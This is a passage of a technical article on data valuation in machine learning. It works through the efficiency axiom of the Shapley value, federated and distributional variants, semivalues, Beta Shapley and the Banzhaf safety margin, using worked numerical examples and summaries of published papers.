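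Unequal probabilities of delivery change the shares even when the data are equally good. If A always delivers and B and C each deliver half the time, the average gain is 0.2275 and the shares are 0.1675 for A, 0.075 for B and −0.015 for C, so A gets more than twice as much as B.

### Rounds of federated learning

Federated learning trains one model on data that stay with their owners, called clients. In each round, the server sends out the current model, clients train it on their own data, and the server averages the results. To reduce communication, the server usually picks only a random subset of clients in each round.

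*A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (Wang, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) treats each round as a separate game among the selected clients. The payoff of a subset S is the performance the model would reach if the server started from its current model and averaged only the updates from S. Clients not selected in a round get zero for that round. As in In-Run Data Shapley, the shares in each round add up to the actual change in performance, and the shares over the whole run add up to the final performance minus the initial one. Wang and colleagues write the total as the final performance alone, which assumes that the untrained model scores zero.

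The server already holds all the updates it needs, so the method requires no extra communication. The total also suits the use that Wang and colleagues describe, in which insurers, possibly competitors, train a joint risk model and must divide the profit that this one model earns.

The shares, however, depend on which clients the server selects. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, gave two of ten clients identical data from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained for 10 rounds with 3 random clients per round and repeated the experiment 50 times. With this sampling, the server selects exactly one of the two clients in about 47% of rounds on average. In 65% of the runs, the gap between the two clients' values was more than half of the larger value. The two values are equal on average, but Fan and colleagues argue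 that this does not make the rule fair, because the model is trained only once.

To fix this, Fan and colleagues estimate what the unselected clients would have contributed. They set up a table with a row for each round and a column for each subset of clients, where each entry is the improvement the subset would have produced in that round. The server observes only the entries for subsets of the selected clients. Fan and colleagues estimate the rest with low-rank matrix completion, a method from recommender systems that fills gaps in a table by assuming a few patterns explain most of it. They expect such patterns because clients with similar data produce similar columns and successive rounds produce similar rows. They then compute Shapley values over all clients in every row. The server must use all clients in at least one round, which takes about as much communication as four extra rounds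 with 3 of 10 clients.

In tests on synthetic data and three image datasets, identical clients' values were closer together under the completed rule than under the original one. If the absolute errors in each column of the completed table sum to at most δ, identical clients' values differ by at most 4δ/N, where N is the number of clients.

But the completed values divide a different total. Suppose that the three sources are clients in a single round, with the gains in the table above, and the server selects A and C:

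| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated Shapley value, A and C selected | 0.17 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Average over the three possible pairs | 0.107 | 0.107 | −0.02 | 0.193 |
| Completed value | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.27 |

The model improved by 0.14. With perfect completion, the completed values add up to 0.27, the improvement all three clients would have produced together. Paying them in full would require money that the actual improvement did not generate. Averaging over the possible pairs treats A and B equally and divides the expected gain, V_2 − V_0, but this expected gain does not match the gain from the pair the server selected.

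Fan and colleagues leave full division out of their fairness conditions because they care only about clients' relative contributions. That is reasonable for comparing clients, but paying out a fixed sum would require a further rule to make the values add up to it.

### The value of a point from a population

So far, the set of players has been fixed. In *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020) make the dataset random because a point's ordinary Shapley value applies only to the dataset that contains it. A point that is valuable in a seller's data may not be valuable in a buyer's.

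The distributional Shapley value ν(z) of a point z is its ordinary Shapley value averaged over random datasets, each made up of z and m − 1 independent draws from a population. It therefore depends on z, the population, m and the payoff, but not on any particular dataset.

Ghorbani and colleagues prove that ν(z) is also the average marginal contribution of z to a random dataset of random size:

1. The ordinary Shapley value gives each coalition size from 0 to m − 1 the same weight, 1/m.
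2. Because the other points are independent draws from the same population, every subset of j of them has the same distribution as j fresh draws.
3. The average marginal contribution of z to the subsets of size j therefore has the same expected value as its contribution to j fresh draws.
4. Averaging over the sizes gives ν(z) = (1/m) × the sum, for j = 0 to m − 1, of E[v(S_j with z) − v(S_j)], where S_j is a set of j random points.

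The same formula gives the replacement for efficiency. If z is also a random draw, S_j with z is simply a random dataset of j + 1 points. Let u_k be the expected payoff from k random points. The average value of a random point is then (1/m) × [(u_1 − u_0) + ... + (u_m − u_(m−1))], which telescopes to

E[ν(z)] = (u_m − u_0)/m.

So the values of m random points sum, on average, to the expected payoff of m points minus the baseline. The values of the points in one particular dataset need not sum to that dataset's payoff, because each point's value is averaged over the other points it could have been drawn with instead of being computed from the ones actually in the dataset.

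Estimating a mean makes the gap easy to compute. Ghorbani and colleagues let the payoff of a dataset be the population variance, R², minus the squared error of the dataset's average as an estimate of the population mean μ. The empty set scores zero. The value of a point z is then

ν(z) = (1/m) × [R²(1 − 1/m) + C_m × (R² − (z − μ)²)],

where C_m = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/m². The constant in their appendix is slightly larger because of a sign error. The first term is an equal share of the expected payoff. The second raises the value of points closer to the mean than average and lowers the value of points farther away.

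Suppose that every point is −1 or +1 with equal probability, so μ = 0 and R² = 1, and take m = 2. Every point has a value of 0.25, so the values of any pair sum to 0.5. A pair with one −1 and one +1 estimates the mean perfectly and has a payoff of 1, while a pair of equal points has a payoff of 0. The values therefore sum to the average payoff of a pair, although no actual pair has a payoff of 0.5.

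Larger datasets reduce the gap only slowly. For 100 points from a normal distribution, the sum of the values has a mean of 0.99R² and a standard deviation of about 0.23R², while the payoff has a standard deviation of only about 0.014R². If a dataset has one point far above the mean and another far below it, their errors largely cancel in the dataset's average, but both points still have low values.

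As with fixed datasets, the total also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding a constant C to the payoff of every dataset large enough to train on raises each point's value by C/m, and so raises the total for m points by C. *Efficient Computation and Analysis of Distributional Shapley Values* (Kwon, Rivas and Zou, 2020) derives formulas for linear regression, using the constant that gives the simplest formula. With normally distributed inputs, this constant makes every value negative, even for a point whose label is exactly right. The ranking is unaffected, but the values couldn't be used as payments without first choosing a different baseline.

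### Selling points to buyers

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested their distributional values as prices in a case study. A broker sells a set of 100 or 500 points to buyers who each hold a private set of the same size. The broker cannot see the buyers' data, so it lists the distributional values as prices. Each buyer then computes ordinary Shapley values on the combined data. The study used four public datasets, on forest types, hospital readmissions, body postures and faults in electric drives.

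The broker and buyers generally ranked the points similarly. Even where the rank correlation was only about 0.6, their totals for the whole set were close, and the broker's estimates were approximately unbiased. On the hospital data, adding points in the broker's order improved the buyer's model about as fast as adding them in the buyer's order, and considerably faster than adding them at random.

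The totals agree on average only if the broker chooses the right dataset size m. The average value is (u_m − u_0)/m, so when the payoff is close to its maximum, halving m nearly doubles the average price. Ghorbani and colleagues recommend setting m close to the size of the training sets that developers use. Here that is the size of the buyer's data after the purchase, which is twice the size of the set for sale.

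Even if the broker and a buyer agree on the total, the purchase may not be worth that much to the buyer. In the mean-estimation example, suppose the buyer has 100 points and purchases 100 more. The expected squared error falls from 0.01R² to 0.005R², a gain of 0.005R². However, the Shapley values of the purchased points sum on average to half of the payoff of all 200 points, or about 0.498R², which is roughly a hundred times the gain. The Shapley values divide the whole improvement over having no data, but the buyer's original 100 points had already achieved most of that improvement. The case study tests whether two valuations agree, not whether a buyer would accept the prices.

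### Owners with random samples

When owners sell or contribute whole datasets, adding up the values of each owner's points can give a different answer from treating each owner as a player. Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues give an example in *DU-Shapley* with two kinds of point, x1 and x2, and a payoff of 1 for any dataset that contains both. Owner 1 has one x1, owner 2 has one x2 and owner 3 has two copies of x2. The extra copy is useless, so owners 2 and 3 should get the same amount. With the owners as players, the values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

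With the points as players, x1 is worth 3/4 and each copy of x2 is worth 1/12. Owner 3 then gets 1/6, twice as much as owner 2. Both divisions add up to 1, so efficiency does not determine which players to use.

Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, treat data owners as players but let each owner contribute a random sample. In one of their examples, two hospitals each hold a million records but may share only 500 per training round. Another round would use different records and give different Shapley values. Jia and Pei therefore report the mean and variance of each owner's Shapley value over possible samples.

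As with random training, the owners' mean values add up to the expected gain. Their variances do not add up to the variance of the gain, because the owners' values move together. In the earlier example where the full-data model scores 0.74 or 0.80, suppose the difference comes from which records the owners sampled. The value of each of the three sources then moves up or down by 0.01, so each has a variance of 0.0001 and the variances sum to 0.0003. The total gain moves up or down by 0.03, so its variance is 0.0009. To know how uncertain the total payment is, a buyer also needs the covariances.

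Jia and Pei estimate the mean and variance of each owner's Shapley value by drawing new samples many times and averaging marginal contributions over random orders within each draw. In one test, they divided white wine data among ten owners by alcohol content and scored a linear regression that predicted wine quality. With 100 random orders per draw, increasing the number of draws from 10 to 200 cut the typical error in an owner's estimated mean from about 0.01 to about 0.0025. With 10 draws, using ten times as many orders reduced the variance of that estimate by only 38%. They conclude that when computation is limited, adding draws is the better way to stabilise the means, but estimating the variance also requires many orders.

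The proof that the variance estimate is unbiased assumes an exact Shapley value for every draw. When each value is estimated from a limited number of orders, their randomness adds to the differences between draws, so the estimated variance is too high on average and an owner can look less reliable than it is.

Garrido-Lucero and colleagues average earlier, defining the payoff of a group of owners as an expectation over their random data. In one case, the payoff is minus the expected squared error of a linear regression. Because the Shapley value is linear, the resulting values equal the means of the Shapley values computed on each sample. These means are enough if owners receive fixed payments, but they don't show how the values vary between samples.

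To give a sensible total, their formula for this payoff also needs a separate baseline, such as the error of a model that always predicts zero. For d features, q data points and equally noisy owners, the payoff is d/(d + 1 − q), which is negative once q exceeds d + 1. They set q = 0 for the empty group, which gives it a payoff of d/(d + 1), higher than that of any trained model. With 10 features and 50 points, the total to divide would be about −1.17, even though the data are useful.

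### What happens with many owners

*DU-Shapley* and *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* fix the set of owners. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* instead keeps one owner's dataset fixed and draws the other n − 1 owners at random from a population. Averaging the marginal contributions, which fall as 1/k, over all coalition sizes gives a leading term for owner i's value:

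(size of i's dataset / average size) × c_i × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(n − 1))/n.

To a first approximation, c_i measures how much the payoff would change if the pooled data became more like owner i's data. It is positive if the owner's data differ from the population's in a helpful direction and negative if the direction is harmful. The sum in the last factor grows like log n, so the leading term shrinks like (log n)/n. The remaining error shrinks faster, like 1/n.

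The total that the owners divide comes entirely from that smaller error. The owners' differences from the population average to zero when weighted by dataset size, and so do their leading terms. The grand coalition's payoff approaches a fixed level as n grows, so the average share is a fixed total divided by n. With 1,000 owners and a total gain of 0.27, the average share is 0.00027. An owner with a dataset of average size and c_i = 0.1 has a leading term of about 0.00075, nearly three times as large.

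If an analyst reported only the leading terms, the relative error for any owner with a nonzero c_i would therefore tend to zero as n grows, but the reported values would add up to roughly zero instead of 0.27. Small errors in the same direction accumulate over many owners, so accurate individual values do not guarantee an accurate total.

The convergence is also slow, because the relative error shrinks like 1/log n. For 3,500 owners, the largest number in the paper's synthetic experiment, 1/log n is about 0.12. The theorem assumes that the payoff depends smoothly on the mix of the pooled data and not directly on the amount, so it may not describe models whose performance depends mainly on how much data they have.

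## Dropping the axiom: the argument and the rules that remain

Nearly all the rules described so far divide some total in full, at least on average, and most of the difficulty has been in choosing that total. Kwon and Zou avoid the choice by dropping the efficiency axiom. They want to give more weight to marginal contributions to small coalitions, which they find less noisy, but the Shapley value, which weights all coalition sizes equally, is the only rule that satisfies the other axioms and divides the total in full. Wang and Jia also drop the axiom, because the Banzhaf value's rankings are more stable when training is noisy.

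### Objections to full division

The efficiency axiom only requires the players' shares to add up to the total, and the shares can be useful even if nobody is paid. SHAP, for example, divides a prediction among input features. This answers the objection that the classical theory assumes a payoff players can transfer to one another, whereas 0.15 of accuracy can't be transferred to source A.

Where money does change hands, we can make it the payoff. Suppose a customer pays $90,000 for any model with an expected accuracy of at least 0.75. In the three-source example, only AB and ABC reach that level, so A and B get $45,000 each and C, which no longer affects any payoff, gets nothing. Splitting the fee in proportion to the accuracy shares would give A and B $50,000 each and charge C $10,000. Both divisions add up to $90,000, so the axiom applies to either choice, and the objection is a reason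 to choose the payoff carefully.

Kwon and Zou's main argument concerns rankings. Multiplying every Shapley value by the same positive constant changes the sum but not the order, so the new values identify the same low-quality data. This is correct for somebody who only wants to find the worst examples in one dataset, since the total is irrelevant to that task.

However, the argument covers only multiples of the Shapley value, and Kwon and Zou go on to propose different rules. Their own axioms exclude the multiples because they include a stronger form of the null player axiom, under which a player who adds the same amount c to every coalition gets c. A doubled Shapley value would give that player 2c.

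The rules that do satisfy their remaining axioms can rank sources differently from the Shapley value. Suppose that sources D and E are copies of each other. Either one raises accuracy by 0.20, and the second adds nothing. Source F adds 0.08 to any coalition. The Shapley values of D, E and F are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.08, so D ranks above F. Their leave-one-out values are 0, 0 and 0.08, so F ranks above D. Anyone who drops the axiom therefore has to decide how much credit overlapping data deserve, even though rescaling preserves rankings.

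Kwon and Zou also write that the requirement "might not be sensible nor verifiable in practice". The claim about verification is the weaker of the two, because the total is the easiest part of the Shapley calculation to verify. It depends on only two payoffs, those of the grand coalition and the empty set, and repeated runs can estimate both closely. Checking one player's share exactly requires the payoffs of all the coalitions.

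The total is sensible only if someone cares about the grand coalition's model. If a developer plans to keep only the best quarter of the data, v(N) is the expected performance of a model that nobody will use.

Sometimes the grand coalition cannot form. Martino (2020), in *Probabilistic Values for Simplicial Complexes*, studies games where forbidding a coalition also forbids every coalition that contains it. Suppose a privacy rule prevents anyone from combining A and B. Martino defines the Shapley value for such games by averaging over only the coalitions that a player may join. A adds 0.20 alone and 0.14 when it joins C, so its value is 0.17. B also gets 0.17, and C gets −0.03. These values sum to 0.31, but the best permitted model, trained on A or B alone, gains only 0.20. For sufficiently symmetric cases, Martino replaces v(N) in the efficiency axiom with a weighted sum of the permitted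 coalitions' payoffs. Martino accepts that this condition may seem artificial but says the same of any efficiency condition.

### Values as prospects

Game theorists had dropped the axiom decades earlier, for a different reason. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, distinguish fair division, where efficiency is a natural requirement, from describing the prospects of playing different roles in a game. In his 1988 chapter *Probabilistic values for games*, Weber explains that players assessing their own positions may rely on private information or personal judgement, so there is no reason to expect their assessments to add up to the payoff. Haimanko (2017), in *The Banzhaf Value and General Semivalues for Differentiable Mixed Games*, adds that the axiom is also questionable for measuring voting power.

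Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, made the idea of a prospect precise. A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Roth proved that the Shapley value is a person's utility for playing a game exactly when that person is neutral to two kinds of risk, ordinary and strategic. Someone neutral to ordinary risk is indifferent between playing one of two games chosen by a coin toss and playing a single game with their average payoffs.

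Strategic risk comes from not knowing how the bargaining with other players will turn out. Suppose that k players earn 1 together and nothing unless all of them cooperate. Someone neutral to strategic risk considers a place in this group worth 1/k. Other rules imply other attitudes:

| Players who must cooperate | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 1 |
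| 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 1 |

A player who follows the Banzhaf value would give up a place in a group of three for a guaranteed payment of 0.25. Haimanko describes this as strong aversion to strategic risk, with all players unduly pessimistic about their bargaining abilities. A player who follows the leave-one-out value expects to get everything. Martino calls a set of values optimistic if it adds up to more than the grand coalition's payoff, and pessimistic if it adds up to less.

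In *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining* (1978), Roth extended the analysis to bargaining games without side payments and found that the utility again depends on the attitude to strategic risk. In *The expected utility of playing a game* (1988), he noted that people with different preferences have different utility functions. If each player's value is on a personal scale, the values have no clearly meaningful sum for the efficiency axiom to constrain.

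A training example does not bargain and has no attitude to risk, so only part of this reasoning applies to data. A hospital deciding whether to join a data pool does want to know its own prospects, and a developer may want to know how much one more source would improve a growing dataset. Both can average marginal contributions over the coalitions they consider likely, and these averages need not add up to a fixed total. But describing the values as prospects does not determine how to divide a fixed sum.

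### The semivalue theorem

Dubey and colleagues worked out exactly which rules remain. They assume an unlimited supply of possible players, of whom only finitely many affect the payoffs in any one game, and set the empty coalition's payoff to zero. A semivalue is a rule that gives every player a number in every such game and satisfies four axioms:

1. Linearity, as for the Shapley value.
2. Symmetry: relabelling the players relabels their values in the same way.
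3. Monotonicity: if no player ever lowers a coalition's payoff by joining it, no player's value is negative.
4. Projection: if each player adds a fixed amount of its own to every coalition, that amount is the player's value.

The theorem again uses D_i(t), player i's expected marginal contribution when each other player is present with probability t. For every probability distribution ξ on the interval from 0 to 1, the rule

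φ_i = the integral of D_i(t) dξ(t) from t = 0 to t = 1

is a semivalue. Every semivalue has this form, and different distributions give different semivalues.

The formula describes a simple experiment. Draw t from ξ, let each other player be present with probability t, and record what player i adds. If ξ is uniform, the result is the Shapley value. If t is always 1/2, it is the Banzhaf value, and if t is always 1, everyone else is present and it is the leave-one-out value. In a game with n players, the size weights are

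p_j = C(n−1, j−1) × the integral of t^(j−1) (1 − t)^(n−j) dξ(t),

which is the probability that exactly j − 1 of the other players are present. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, states the theorem in terms of Owen's multilinear extension, where D_i(t) is the slope of the extended payoff in player i's direction at the point where every player takes part with probability t.

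The proof begins with a fixed set of players:

1. Null players get zero. Suppose that i is null in a monotonic game v, a game in which no player ever lowers a payoff by joining. Let a be a game in which i adds nothing and every other player always adds M. If M is large enough, a − v is monotonic too. By projection, i gets zero in a, so by linearity its value in a − v is minus its value in v. By monotonicity neither value can be negative, so both are zero. Every other game in which i is null is the difference of two monotonic games in which i is null, so the result extends to all of them.
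2. If player i has the same marginal contributions in two games, it is null in their difference and so has the same value in both. Its value therefore depends only on its marginal contributions. By linearity it is a weighted sum of them, and by symmetry each weight depends only on the size of the coalition.
3. No weight is negative. For any coalition S without i, take the game that pays 1 to every coalition containing S and at least one more player, and 0 to the rest. Player i changes the payoff only by joining exactly S, so its value is the weight on S. Since the game is monotonic, this weight is at least zero.
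4. The weights sum to one. If i always adds 1 and nobody else adds anything, its value is the sum of the weights, and by projection it is 1.

For a fixed number of players, any non-negative size weights that sum to one therefore define a semivalue. The distribution ξ is needed when a single rule has to cover games of every size. Adding a null player does not change the other players' values, so the weights for n players and for n + 1 players must be consistent.

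Dubey and colleagues complete the proof in two ways. The first uses a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. The weights give the probability that a particular set of other players is present when i arrives, which depends only on the size of the set. De Finetti proved that an infinite sequence of yes-or-no events with this property behaves like tosses of a coin whose bias was itself drawn at random. Here the bias is t, and ξ is its distribution. The second proof recovers ξ from its moments. In the game where k players must all cooperate to earn 1, each of them has a value equal to the average of t^(k−1), and these averages determine the distribution.

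Some rules work only for a particular number of players. With three sources, we can put all the weight on joining exactly one other source, which gives A and B 0.12 each and C −0.06. If we add a fourth source that never changes anything, no non-negative weights for four players reproduce the three-player values in every game. In the theorem, p_2 is the average of 2t(1 − t), which cannot exceed 1/2, but this rule needs p_2 = 1. Somebody valuing one dataset of fixed size can still choose any weights for the coalition sizes.

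Kwon and Zou define a semivalue by linearity, symmetry and their stronger null player axiom, and leave out monotonicity, so their theorem allows any real weights with the right sum, including negative ones. With three sources, the weights could be 1, 1 and −1. A source that adds nothing alone or to a single other source, but raises the accuracy of the other two together by 0.10, would then have a value of −0.10, although adding it never lowers accuracy.

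Shapley's axioms don't need to include monotonicity, because efficiency already forces every size weight to be 1/n. Anyone who drops efficiency has to add monotonicity to rule out negative weights. The weights Kwon and Zou use in practice are all positive.

### What a semivalue adds up to

The players' average marginal contributions at size j sum to n(V_j − V_(j−1)), as in the second proof of efficiency. A semivalue gives this size the weight p_j instead of 1/n, so the total is

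φ_1 + ... + φ_n = n × [p_1(V_1 − V_0) + p_2(V_2 − V_1) + ... + p_n(V_n − V_(n−1))].

In the three-source example, the steps multiplied by three are 0.40, 0.18 and 0.23. The Banzhaf weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, because each of the two other sources is present with probability 1/2. The total is therefore 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.0575 = 0.2475, which agrees with the sum of the individual values:

| Rule | Size weights | A | B | C | Sum |
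|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.1425 | 0.1425 | −0.0375 | 0.2475 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.23 |
| Each source alone | 1, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |

The Shapley values sum to the full rise in accuracy, 0.27, so A's value of 0.15 is 56% of that rise. A's Banzhaf value, 0.1425, is the average change in accuracy when A joins a random selection of the other sources. But dividing it by the sum of the Banzhaf values, 0.2475, does not give A's fraction of any gain in accuracy, because no coalition has a gain of 0.2475.

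The total depends on how steep the learning curve is at the coalition sizes that get the most weight. With three sources the totals are fairly close, but they can differ greatly in large datasets. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and k of them raise accuracy by 0.4k/(k + 10) on average, so that most of the improvement comes from the first hundred. The Shapley values sum to 0.396, the full gain. The Banzhaf values sum to only about 0.015, because nearly all random coalitions contain around 500 examples, where the curve is almost flat. The leave-one-out values sum to about 0.004.

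The Banzhaf values can also add up to much more than the payoff. If 101 players together earn 1 whenever a majority of them cooperate, the values add up to about 8.

Collecting the terms for each V_k in the formula gives

total = n p_n V_n + the sum, for k = 1 to n − 1, of n(p_k − p_(k+1))V_k − n p_1 V_0.

For the total to equal V_n − V_0 in every game, the coefficients of V_1 through V_(n−1) must be zero. Every p_k must then equal p_(k+1), so each weight is 1/n. The Shapley value is therefore the only efficient semivalue.

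Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, proved that this holds even if we consider only games in which every coalition either wins (payoff 1) or loses (payoff 0). In such a game, a player's value is the probability that its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In a majority vote among three players, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/2, so the three probabilities sum to 1.5. But if the players arrive one after another, exactly one creates the majority, so the probabilities should sum to 1.

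Weber traces the mismatch to the players' beliefs. Under the Banzhaf value, each player expects to arrive in the middle, and under the leave-one-out value, each expects to arrive last. In either case, the players cannot all be right about the same order of arrival. Only the uniform distribution, which gives the Shapley value, describes a single process that treats everyone alike. Weber concludes that the Shapley value is the right measure of voting power, and says that rescaling the Banzhaf values to sum to one is like adding apples and oranges, because it combines different people's subjective probabilities.

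This is a good objection to using semivalues as shares of one outcome. It is weaker when we use each value to answer a separate question. We can ask what would happen without source A and, separately, what would happen without source B. Both answers can be right even though they don't describe a single sequence of events.

A rule that fails the efficiency axiom in one game may be what the axiom requires in another. Suppose that each source delivers its data with probability 0.5, and that a buyer pays only the sources that deliver. The semivalue with ξ uniform between 0 and 0.5 gives A and B 0.1675 each and C −0.0225. These sum to 0.3125, more than the 0.27 gain from all three sources together. But the buyer makes each payment only half the time, so the average total payment is 0.15625, which equals the average gain.

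### One total, one rule

Kwon and Zou acknowledge that dropping efficiency means losing uniqueness, which they call a potential drawback. Their Proposition 3 partly restores uniqueness by showing that two semivalues with the same total in every game are the same rule. For the proof, they cite a theorem from a handbook survey, Monderer and Samet (2002), *Variations on the shapley value*.

The formula for the total also gives a direct proof. If two rules have the same total in every game, their coefficients of V_n are equal, so they have the same p_n. Comparing the coefficients of V_(n−1) then shows that they have the same p_(n−1), and so on down to p_1.

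Kwon and Zou suggest that this could help a practitioner who has prior knowledge of the total. But knowing the total for one dataset is not enough to single out a rule. In the three-source example, the Shapley values are 0.15 each for A and B and −0.03 for C, which add up to 0.27. The semivalue in which each other source is present with probability 0.388 has the same total, but it gives A and B 0.1515 each and C −0.0330. With n players there are n − 1 weights to choose freely, and a single total gives only one equation. The practitioner would have to specify how the total depends on the whole learning curve, which amounts to choosing the weights.

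No semivalue always adds up to half the gain. The payoffs between V_0 and V_n would again have to cancel, which would make all the weights equal. Each weight would then be 1/(2n), so the weights would sum to 1/2 instead of 1. A total of twice the gain is impossible for the same reason.

Any claim that the Shapley value is unique therefore needs efficiency or an equivalent condition on the total. Ghorbani and Zou's original claim fails because it has no such condition, while Ghorbani and colleagues include efficiency in their list of axioms.

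By Proposition 3, any condition that fixes the total in every game leaves at most one semivalue, so uniqueness is not a reason to prefer efficiency to other such conditions. Efficiency does take less information to check, because it involves only the payoffs of the full dataset and the empty set. The total of any other semivalue also depends on the average payoff of coalitions of intermediate size. For the leave-one-out total with 20 sources, that means training 20 more models, and for the Banzhaf total it means estimating the average payoffs at nearly every size.

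## Choosing the weights: Beta Shapley and the Banzhaf family

Without the efficiency axiom, the weights on coalition sizes have to be chosen by some other criterion. Kwon and Zou favour the sizes at which good and bad data are easiest to tell apart. Wang and Jia choose the weights that maximize how large errors in the performance scores must be to reverse a ranking. These criteria lead to different rules, and neither involves the sum of the values.

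### Why large coalitions carry little signal

One more example rarely changes a model much when it has already trained on thousands. Kwon and Zou note that when the payoff is a log-likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the right answers, the effect of adding a point to a coalition of size k typically shrinks like 1/k².

A small effect could still be useful if we could measure it precisely. In Theorem 1, Kwon and Zou study this precision by fixing one data point z and drawing the other n − 1 points at random. The average contribution Δ_j(z) varies with the points drawn, and its variance is approximately j²ζ/n, where ζ measures how much a single other member of the coalition affects z's expected contribution.

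This formula alone doesn't show that large coalitions are worse, because ζ also depends on j and usually shrinks as j grows. In the mean-estimation example, the payoff is R² minus the squared error of the dataset's average. For large j, the expected value of Δ_j(z) is about (2R² − (z − μ)²)/j², and its standard deviation is about 2R|z − μ|/(j√n), so the signal-to-noise ratio falls like 1/j. With 500 points and a z that is two standard deviations from the mean, the ratio is about 1 at j = 10 and about 0.5 at j = 20.

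The theorem covers only coalition sizes that grow more slowly than √n, which for 500 points means sizes well below 22. It also assumes a condition that Kwon and Zou checked only numerically. For larger coalitions, they rely on experiments with simulated regression and classification problems of 500 points, where the signal-to-noise ratio generally fell as the coalitions grew.

They also took 200 training points from real datasets, mislabelled a random 10% of them, and compared the average contributions of the clean and mislabelled points at each coalition size. The two averages were far apart in small coalitions. In coalitions of more than about 150 points, their confidence bands overlapped in all four datasets in the main comparison. The Shapley value puts a quarter of its weight on coalitions of those sizes.

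### The Beta weights

Beta Shapley draws t, the chance that each other player is present, from a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1, with density proportional to t^(β−1) (1 − t)^(α−1). The integral for the size weights then has a closed form:

p_j = C(n−1, j−1) × [β(β+1)...(β+j−2)] × [α(α+1)...(α+n−j−1)] / [(α+β)(α+β+1)...(α+β+n−2)],

where an empty product equals 1. On average, each other player is present with probability β/(α + β). Raising α shifts weight to small coalitions, and raising β shifts it to large ones. Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value, Beta(1,β) approaches the leave-one-out value as β grows, and if α and β are equal and both grow, the rule approaches the Banzhaf value.

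In the three-source example, the weights have these effects:

| Rule | Size weights | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4,1) | 0.667, 0.267, 0.067 | 0.174 | 0.174 | −0.018 | 0.330 |
| Beta(1,1), Shapley | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.150 | 0.150 | −0.030 | 0.270 |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.067, 0.267, 0.667 | 0.132 | 0.132 | −0.036 | 0.228 |

Kwon and Zou recommend Beta(16,1) for many settings. With 200 points, the coalitions it averages over contain about 12 other points on average, and a point's contribution to the empty coalition gets 15 times as much weight as under the Shapley value. In the earlier case of 1,000 examples whose learning curve rises by 0.396, the Beta(16,1) values add up to about 4.7, although accuracy cannot exceed 1.

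Kwon and Zou also prove that, for large datasets, sampling data points in proportion to the magnitude of their Beta Shapley values gives the most precise estimate of a model's parameters. The result doesn't help to choose α and β, because it covers the ordinary Shapley value as well as Beta(16,1). With enough data, all these values become proportional to the same quantity, the effect of giving a point slightly more weight in training.

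### How Beta Shapley performed

Kwon and Zou compared the rules on 15 classification datasets, using 200 training points for each, logistic regression as the model and 50 repetitions. In one task, they flipped 10% of the labels and flagged points with unusually low values. The F1 score for this task combines the share of flagged points that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled points that the rule flags. In another task, they trained on 50 of the 200 points, choosing higher-valued points more often and excluding those with negative values.

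| Rule | Finding wrong labels (F1) | Accuracy with 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to one other point | 0.442 | 0.750 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Shapley | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 0.564 |

Points chosen at random gave an accuracy of 0.722, so the rules that favour large coalitions did worse than random selection. The advantage of Beta(16,1) over the Shapley value is much smaller and varies by dataset. In finding wrong labels, Beta(16,1) scored 0.591 on credit card fraud data and the Shapley value scored 0.427, but the two tied on CIFAR-10, and the Shapley value was slightly ahead on Pol. Using only a point's contribution to one other point did worse than Beta(16,1), because training on so few points often fails.

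Real labelling errors gave a similar result. For the three pairs of classes with the most errors in the CIFAR-100 image dataset, Beta(16,1) had an F1 score of 0.307, compared with 0.273 for a specialised method from the researchers who had catalogued those errors.

The best weights depended on the task. When Kwon and Zou started with ten points and added the most valuable ones first, Beta(16,1) improved the model fastest. When they started with the full dataset and removed the least valuable points first, the Shapley value did slightly better than the other rules. They explain that removal starts from a large coalition, so contributions to large coalitions matter more.

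### The safety margin

Kwon and Zou used models with deterministic training, so the noise in their analysis comes from the choice of the other data. Wang and Jia instead start with the noise in the scores, which made Shapley rankings almost unrepeatable in their CIFAR-10 experiment.

Let q_s be the weight that a rule gives to one particular coalition of s other players. When we compare players i and j, their difference in value is

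φ_i − φ_j = the sum, over all coalitions S containing neither, of (q_s + q_(s+1)) × [v(S with i) − v(S with j)],

where s is the size of S. The weights in this sum add up to one, so the difference between the two values is a weighted average of payoff differences.

Noise can easily swap the order of two players whose data are equally good, so Wang and Jia consider only pairs that the true payoffs clearly separate. They call i and j γ-distinguishable if, for every size of S, replacing j by i raises the payoff by at least γ on average. The safety margin is the smallest error in the payoffs that can reverse the order of some γ-distinguishable pair in some game, or produce a tie. They measure the error by its Euclidean norm over all 2^n coalitions.

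The best weights follow in three steps:

1. If replacing j by i raises the payoff by exactly γ at every size, then φ_i − φ_j is γ under every rule.
2. The smallest error that cancels this difference concentrates on the coalitions with the largest weights. Its size is γ divided by the square root of twice the sum of the squared weights.
3. The weights add up to one over 2^(n−2) coalitions. The sum of their squares is smallest, and the margin therefore largest, when they are all equal.

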